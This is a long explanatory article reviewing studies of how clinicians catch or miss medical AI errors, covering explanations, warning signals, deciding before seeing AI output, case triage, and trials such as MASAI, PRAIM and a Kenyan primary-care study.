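Without AI, the clinicians were about 73% accurate. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heatmap showing which areas of the image it had used. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, and adding the heatmap recovered only about a fifth of that loss, bringing accuracy to 63.9%. Some heatmaps highlighted something plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and clinicians still followed the model. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before they can use it. A heatmap doesn't show what the model concluded from the highlighted area, and a bright patch over a rib also covers the lung behind it.

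Later studies of image explanations have been no more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a visual explanation, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In a skin cancer study cited in *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three of them measured the effect on people's performance or confidence.

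Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance, perhaps because they leave the AI's answer too hard to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to an abnormal potassium result in the patient's record would meet that condition, because the clinician can check it in seconds. A heatmap on a chest X-ray usually wouldn't, because the clinician still has to read the X-ray to judge whether the highlighted area matters.

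### Explanations written by a language model

A written explanation is easier to understand than a heatmap, but it can also be more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition. Participants saw the prediction and the model's confidence, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

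In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 images were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the participants' first judgments.

| What the AI displayed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
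| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made lay people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, which lowered both the false override rate and the catch rate. The explanation still helped them more overall than the plain prediction did, because the AI was right five times out of six. By the same figures, the plain prediction would have been better if the AI had been wrong in more than about 42% of cases.

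Much of this is due to how the researchers produced the explanations. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. When the image model misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape and colour in terms that fit melanoma. An explanation helps a reader spot errors only if it is less convincing when the diagnosis is wrong, and a model that has to justify whatever diagnosis it receives can write equally convincing explanations for right and wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians, too, more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

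In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at 12 images of skin conditions and typing up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about roughly four images in five. Its wrong predictions did not significantly affect the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it.

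The wrong advice did little damage to the physicians' accuracy, but their accuracy had little room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, they gave the right diagnosis for only about one in nine of its errors, so they were a poor safeguard against wrong advice.

They also rejected much of the AI's correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right for about 33% of the images, and their three diagnoses included the right one for about 60%. Since the AI was right about 80% of the time, they must have ranked another diagnosis above its correct one in well over half of cases, and left the correct one out in about a quarter. The plain prediction raised their first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference was not statistically significant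 (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 better). If it is real, the explanation mainly raised the false override rate, because wrong predictions made little difference in any format.

The explanations did help physicians in one way. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08), which could help them decide when to ask a dermatologist. But Xu and colleagues gave the physicians only an image, without the patient's history or an examination. In a clinic, physicians would probably be more accurate on their own, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy by more.

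### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning can direct a clinician's attention to the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. The group that ran the trial of planted errors in Pakistan tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. Seventy-two physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families.

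The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points per case. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues may have offset about half that loss. However, the two trials used different models and physicians.

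The score combines sound and flawed advice, so we cannot tell from it how much more often physicians caught errors or whether they wrongly rejected sound advice more or less often. Favourable ratings may also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. The trial does not separate the effects of the two cues. The benchmark reminder probably contributed less, because it was the same in every case and did not help physicians find the three errors. If ChatGPT got more than half of the benchmark right, the reminder would also have made the advice look more reliable than it was, because half of the recommendations in the trial contained a planted error.

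A signal of this kind helps only if it flags enough of the AI's errors. Suppose a clinician catches 40% of the AI's errors without a signal. With one, the clinician checks more carefully when the light is red and catches 70% of those errors, but relaxes when it is green and catches only 20%. The overall catch rate then depends on the share of errors that get a red light.

| Share of the AI's errors with a red light | Clinician's catch rate |
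|---|---|
| 80% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% |

In this example, a signal that misses more than 60% of the errors is worse than none. False warnings are also a problem. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the light turns red for 80% of its errors and 10% of its right answers, about 70% of the red lights will be false alarms. Clinicians may start to ignore the red lights, or may override right answers because of them.

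Planted errors are probably easier for other language models to detect than real ones. The researchers wrote errors that ChatGPT had not made, so there was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make them. But language models learn from much of the same text, so if ChatGPT mistakes a rare disease for a common one, the other three may do the same and the light will be green. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with ChatGPT's own mistakes to find out how much the signal helps in practice.

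### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgment so that the person has to think the problem through. Clinicians used cognitive forcing before diagnostic AI, in forms such as checklists, pauses before a final diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

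The study's 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table covers how participants chose which ingredient to remove, and its last row is calculated from the first two.

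| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |

Cognitive forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27% and lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing removed less than half of the harm. It also seems to have raised the false override rate from about 28% to 33%, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. With an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by about four points. The rise in false overrides is estimated roughly from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but the lack of an overall gain is clear.

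The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than the other two. Participants found these designs more complex than the simple ones, and they tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most. A hospital that let its staff choose a design might therefore get the one that protects patients least. Buçinca and colleagues also tested a warning that appeared when the AI was uncertain and stated the AI's confidence, but it did no better than the explanation alone.

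The evidence for forcing in medical decisions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Forcing had the least effect on people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who read the AI's analysis first. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists make an estimate for every image without AI two weeks before they saw the AI's figure, and some still changed correct judgments to wrong ones.

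Xu and colleagues also compared the two orders, with randomly assigned participants. Some physicians diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. The rest saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered their answer after the suggestion disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about nine points. However, the paper reports that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. Seeing it first also increased the share of "deferential" physicians, who got answers right only when the AI did. With written explanations, that share rose by 19 percentage points.

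The measure of deference is weak for these physicians because each saw only two or three images that the AI had got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those images wrong about three times in four, and could then be counted as deferential. Many of the physicians counted as deferential may therefore not have known the answer, though this doesn't explain why the share differed between the two orders.

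Deciding first also takes time. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out that an independent reading, or a delay before the AI's findings appear, reduces the efficiency the AI could offer. A radiologist who has to read every scan unaided before turning on the AI saves almost no reading time. In colonoscopy, deciding first would mean inspecting the colon once without the software and again with it.

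There are still two good reasons to consider having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output. First, every case leaves a record of the clinician's initial diagnosis, so a hospital can count how often clinicians abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Second, clinicians continue to make unaided diagnoses every day, which may protect their skill, though these experiments were far too short to test that. They also didn't test the situation described in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, where a system works well for months and then suddenly begins to miss heart murmurs. Deciding first could help more there than in a session where the AI is wrong every few cases, because a clinician who has already listened to the heart has an independent finding to compare with the output.

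### Passing only the uncertain cases to a clinician

Some systems let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and pass the rest to a clinician. The developer or hospital might set thresholds so that the AI clears every scan on which it puts the probability of disease below 2%, reports disease on every scan above 98%, and sends the rest to a radiologist. The clinician then checks fewer outputs, and a larger share of them are wrong.

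In a made-up example, an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. It rates 800 of its answers as high confidence, and eight of those are wrong. It rates the other 200 as low confidence, and 42 of those are wrong. Among the scans a radiologist reviews, the radiologist catches half of the AI's errors and overrides 5% of its right answers.

| | Radiologist reviews all 1,000 | Radiologist reviews the 200 uncertain scans |
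|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 25 | 21 |
| AI errors missed on review | 25 | 21 |
| Errors the radiologist adds | 48 | 8 |
| AI errors nobody reviews | 0 | 8 |
| Total errors left | 73 | 37 |

Having the radiologist review only the uncertain scans (right-hand column) halves the number of errors and requires a fifth as many reviews. The radiologist is no more skilled under this arrangement, but sees far fewer correct AI answers and so wrongly overrides fewer of them. Almost three-quarters of the overrides are right, compared with about a third when the radiologist reviews every scan. The share of AI errors caught falls from 50% to 42%, because the radiologist never sees eight of the 50.

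The assumption that the radiologist performs equally well on both sets of scans is doubtful. Scans that the AI is uncertain about are probably hard for people too, which would lower the share of errors the radiologist catches. In the example, reviewing the 200 scans is still worthwhile if the radiologist catches more than 19% of the errors. The change in the mix of cases may also affect the radiologist's judgment. Someone who sees disease in one scan in three instead of one in a hundred will expect to find it, and may see it where there is none. Agarwal and colleagues simulated the benefits of dividing cases, using data from experiments in which radiologists read an ordinary mix, and did not test a divided workflow in a trial.

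Sending radiologists only the uncertain scans could improve or weaken their skill. They have to exercise judgment on every scan and are less tempted to copy the AI's answer. But they see few normal scans, and recognizing disease depends partly on knowing how much healthy people vary. Trainees would have the greatest difficulty because they would start with the hardest cases.

Confident errors remain the main danger. An AI can assign high confidence to its reading of an image unlike any in its training data, such as one from a new scanner or a patient with a rare disease. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* therefore recommends testing whether a system can decline to classify unfamiliar images, and what happens when the AI or the clinician is uncertain. Hospitals can have someone read a random sample of the cases the AI has settled, but a small sample can easily miss errors. If 1% of the settled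 scans are wrong, a sample of 40 has only about a one-in-three chance of including an error.

### Training clinicians to expect errors

Training is supposed to help clinicians catch more of the AI's errors by teaching them how it fails. The Pakistani trials are poor evidence on whether it does, because every participant had taken a course. A registry entry for the trial of warning cues lists at least 10 hours of instruction on language models, including practice. The cues still improved the trained physicians' scores, so training left room for other remedies. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some physicians to a course and others to none, then give both groups the same flawed advice.

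*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot of such a course for second-year medical students, who attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a web application with a chatbot. Exercises like this have an advantage over a lecture alone because students can experience being misled. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis without AI in which interventions at the moment of decision worked better than teaching people about bias beforehand. A clinician who has learned about automation bias can still fail to recognize it in a particular case.

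The most useful training may be specific to the tool. A radiologist who learns that the software often misses tumours near the chest wall can check that area every time, which would catch more of the missed tumours without making the radiologist distrust the software's other results. The hospital would have to collect the tool's errors, tell its staff about them and revise the training after each software update.

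### Planting errors to keep clinicians alert

A hospital that plants errors to measure how many its clinicians catch could also use them to keep clinicians alert. Clinicians see mistakes more often when some are planted, and the software can show them immediately whether they caught each planted one.

The Dratsch and Qazi experiments used planted errors to measure people's performance, so they did not test whether regular planted errors with feedback improve checking. A trial would give these to some clinicians and not others, then compare how often each group caught the AI's real errors and how often it overrode correct answers. Suppose an AI is wrong in ten of 1,000 cases, and planted errors raise the catch rate from 50% to 70%. Clinicians then catch two more real errors. But if planted errors also make them more suspicious, so that they override 1.5% of the AI's correct answers instead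 of 1%, they reject about five more correct answers and patients are worse off.

Immediate feedback could prevent this if the software also told clinicians when they had wrongly overridden a right answer. The software would need cases with known diagnoses, such as old scans whose outcomes the hospital has since confirmed. A monthly session of 20 such scans, some with right AI outputs and some with wrong ones, would avoid the risk of a planted error reaching a patient's record, but clinicians would know they were being tested.

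### Scheduled work without AI

Regular sessions without AI are meant to preserve the skill clinicians need to correct its errors. They might increase the share of errors that clinicians catch in the long run, but they wouldn't help a clinician who has the skill and doesn't use it.

The colonoscopy studies offer indirect evidence on whether AI-free sessions help preserve unaided skill, because some of the endoscopists regularly worked without AI while still using it on other days or in other rooms. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell in Poland but held steady or improved in Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI. If AI caused the Polish decline, some AI-free days were not enough to prevent it; otherwise, the Polish study provides no evidence on whether such sessions help. Neither study varied how much unaided work the endoscopists did. A trial of AI-free sessions would have to, for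 example by randomly assigning endoscopists to one day a week without AI, one day a month or none.

Patients are worse off in these unaided sessions if the AI improves detection. If it raises the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points, as in the meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, an endoscopist who works without it one day in five would find adenomas in about 16 fewer patients per 1,000 than one who always uses it. That loss is justified only if unaided practice prevents a larger one elsewhere, and nobody can judge this without knowing how fast skill declines and how much practice preserves it.

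Radiologists and pathologists can largely avoid this drawback by practising on stored images with known diagnoses. Endoscopists can practise recognizing polyps on recorded video, but they can't use it to practise moving the camera to bring a polyp into view.

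## What happens to patients when clinicians work with AI?

AI errors are much rarer in routine breast screening than in the experiments that test whether readers catch them, and those experiments put no patients at risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI on the mammograms of 15,356 German women. The AI failed to rate 13 of the 115 known cancers as high risk. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about four such cancers in that time. The readers in Yan Chen's experiment saw 14 in a set of 60 images.

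Chen's experiment shows that AI can make readers miss cancers, but not whether those misses harm patients more than the AI's detections help them. Trials with patients can measure the net effect. Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The breast screening studies also record a good deal about what happens when radiologists and AI disagree.

### Early computer-aided detection in mammography

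The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998, and American clinics adopted it widely. A radiologist read the mammogram, then displayed the software's marks, looked again and made the final decision.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly clear) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so radiologists recalled about 30 more of every 1,000 women without cancer for further tests. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom radiologists correctly flag) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000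 mammograms hardly changed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with detection software and 130,000 read without it, all taken on newer, digital equipment. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

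Neither study was randomized, so differences between clinics or patients may have hidden a small benefit. The older programs also marked many harmless spots, so their results don't predict what a more accurate AI will do. But a radiologist made the final decision on each of these mammograms, and that did not make the software useful or prevent the extra recalls and biopsies.

### One radiologist and AI against two radiologists

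The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest randomized test of AI in breast screening so far. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the programme's standard reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

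For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image, but the risk score was visible from the start, so even the first reading was not independent of the AI.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are found between screenings, and include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after the screening.

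| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

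The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously. Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. This brings the totals to about 420 women diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomization should have given the two groups nearly equal numbers of women with cancer.

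Chance may account for part of that gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next screening, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers (those still confined to the milk ducts). Needless diagnosis is therefore less likely to explain most of the gap. The next round of screening will be a better test, because cancers found early should be missing from it. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study that round.

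MASAI is good evidence that this way of organizing screening is safe and saves work. For most women in the AI group, the software replaced a second radiologist, so the trial didn't compare the same radiologist with and without AI. The 16 radiologists worked at a single site, nearly all had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and all the mammograms came from one make of machine. A department with less experienced staff couldn't count on the same result with one reader.

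### A prompt when the radiologist disagrees

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read each mammogram independently, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI from the Berlin company Vara. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the viewer.

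The AI tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. The radiologist first read the most suspicious 1.5% without help. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, a prompt to look again appeared, showing the area the AI had flagged. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues call this feature the safety net.

| Step in the AI-supported group | Number |
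|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 |
| Examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Prompt shown because the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Prompt accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted prompt | 541 |
| Cancers found in those women | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts. A conference of radiologists then reviewed the accepted cases and recalled half of the women. Of those recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI-supported group.

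After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled slightly fewer women. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the prompt could account for most of the gain. The second radiologist might have noticed some of these cancers without a prompt, so Eisemann and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the cancers would otherwise have been missed.

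The safety net is one way to have radiologists decide before seeing the AI's answer, and it avoids much of the extra time this usually takes. The radiologist reads every image anyway, and an alert appears only when the radiologist's reading and the AI's result differ on a highly suspicious case. Median reading time was 99 seconds when the safety net was involved and 30 seconds for examinations the AI did not classify with confidence.

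### Cancers in images that the AI called normal

In PRAIM's AI-supported group, radiologists also checked the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers it had missed. They recalled 1,905 women to find these cancers, so about 1% of the recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Reading a tagged examination took 39 seconds on average, which comes to about 84 hours of one radiologist's time for each cancer found.

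Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. On these figures, reading the tagged examinations did little for patients other than the 20 women whose cancers the AI had missed.

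The tag may also have made cancers harder to notice. Radiologists in the control group, who read without the AI's help, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI would have tagged as normal. That is 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group. At the control group's rate, the radiologists with AI would have found about 36 cancers in the tagged examinations instead of 20. The difference is in the direction expected from Chen's experiment, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain it. Radiologists in both groups also referred about 5% of these examinations to the conference, which would be surprising if the tag had made them careless. Even if the tag made radiologists miss 16 cancers, the safety net found many more than that.

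The way PRAIM assigned women to the two groups weakens every comparison between them. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to clear the examinations tagged as normal quickly, then switched to their old software for the rest, so the control group contained more of the suspicious cases. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a relative difference of about 8%. Adjusting for the AI's rating and for which radiologists read the images more than doubled that difference.

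The adjusted result held up under many alternative analyses, including one that tested for an effect where none should exist. Unlike MASAI's result, however, it depends on the statistical model used for the adjustment, and some of the researchers worked for Vara. PRAIM is most useful for its record of the prompts, which shows what radiologists did each time they disagreed with a highly suspicious rating.

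### The flags that radiologists dismissed

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the PRAIM prompts. Eisemann and colleagues don't know whether those rejections spared women needless tests or missed cancers, and left the question to a follow-up after two to three years. If 5% of the women concerned had cancer, radiologists would have dismissed 58 correct warnings.

In the MASAI trial, the software flagged roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women). According to Springer Medicine, the software flagged 490 examinations in this way. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer, and dismissed the other 301 flags.

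The whole AI-supported group later had about 82 interval cancers. Even if all of them were in women whose flags radiologists had dismissed, the other 219 dismissals would have been right, at least until the next screening. Radiologists also recalled 53 flagged women who turned out not to have cancer. They therefore dismissed between 81% and 85% of the false alarms among these flags, a much higher rate than Chen's readers achieved with false marks.

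The false override rate is far less certain. Radiologists overrode between 0% and 38% of the correct flags, depending on how many of the 82 cancers were among the flags they dismissed. Cancers found only at the next screening could push the figure higher. The researchers would have to report the later outcomes of the 301 women to narrow the range.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared what happened to flags from different readers.

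| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers as a share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

When only one reader had flagged an examination, the discussion was three times as likely to end in a recall if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. In *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, Murphy takes this as a sign that radiologists trust the AI too little, which may be right. But a large share of the recalled women would also have cancer if radiologists had recalled only those with the most convincing AI flags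 and correctly dismissed the rest.

The third row shows stronger evidence of under-reliance on the AI. When two radiologists flagged an examination and the AI did not, they recalled 360 women and found nine cancers. Giving more weight to the AI's negative results would have spared many of these women further tests, but it could also have delayed the diagnosis of some of the nine cancers.

The most important question is what happened to the 1,800 women whose AI-only flags were dismissed. If 1% of them had cancer, 18 cancers would have been missed, almost as many as the 19 found. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. Some dismissals are likely to prove wrong. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that, in a screening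 programme without AI, women whose mammograms radiologists had discussed and dismissed were more likely to have cancer later than women whose mammograms neither reader had found suspicious.

Counting every dismissed flag as a false alarm makes a screening method look better than it is. Lehnen and colleagues added AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. This sent 861 more examinations to the conference that decides on further tests, leading to 149 more recalls and the detection of ten more cancers. They classed women as negative if the conference recommended no further tests, so the 100% sensitivity they reported for the three readers together doesn't account for missed cancers.

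### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians in primary care see patients with all kinds of symptoms, unlike in screening, where they answer one yes-or-no question about people who mostly feel well. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool called AI Consult.

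The tool used GPT-4o to check the notes that the officer typed during the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. The officer then decided whether any concern was valid and could follow the advice or ignore it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the estimated odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

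The raw and adjusted results differ in direction partly because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were more likely to get worse regardless of who treated them, the raw comparison would be misleading. Adjustment is reasonable, but neither result shows a clear benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lay between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients.

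The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from better advice, since some patients get worse even after a correct diagnosis and the right treatment. The trial was also far too small to detect a difference in deaths or hospital admissions, which would have required more than 100,000 patients.

The results for diagnosis were better. Physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). The odds of an appropriate treatment plan rose by about as much. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the records may have improved more than the care.

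*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool at the same chain of clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It reports that these results required actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to know what would happen in ordinary use.

### How often the Kenyan clinicians acted on warnings

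The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about the advice was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow the advice fully. Even if the panel had disagreed with all 195 decisions to follow it fully, it would still have disagreed with 521 of the other 805. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem than over-reliance in this trial. The officers may have had some good reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient who refused a test or could not pay for it.

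This may help explain why patients did no better, since a tool can't prevent many treatment failures if clinicians only partly follow its most serious warnings. Acting on a warning can still matter a great deal to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician named Njeri, who said she would have sent one child home if the tool had not checked her work. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. But a few such cases among thousands of visits would barely change the average.

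The alerts provide little evidence of how well the officers caught the AI's mistakes. Only 42 of the 1,000 contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, which is too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The sample also included only red alerts, so it left out cases in which the AI wrongly showed green.

### Did the clinician's review cause the benefit?

A trial that compares care with and without AI measures the combined effect of the software and the people using it. Suppose two hospitals introduce AI and both go from finding 45 cancers a year to finding 51. At the first, the AI flags 48 cancers and the radiologists find three that it missed. At the second, the AI flags 57 cancers and the radiologists dismiss six of them. Both hospitals would report the same improvement, but the radiologists' review raised the number of cancers found by three at the first and lowered it by six at the second.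 Review at the second hospital would be worthwhile only if it spared enough healthy women from further tests.

To tell whether clinicians are correcting the AI's errors or rejecting its correct warnings, researchers need a record of each disagreement and of who turned out to be right. MASAI and PRAIM both show that patients can do well when radiologists work with AI, and that radiologists stop many false alarms. Neither has yet shown how many correct warnings the radiologists rejected, and neither included a group of women whose mammograms were read by AI alone.

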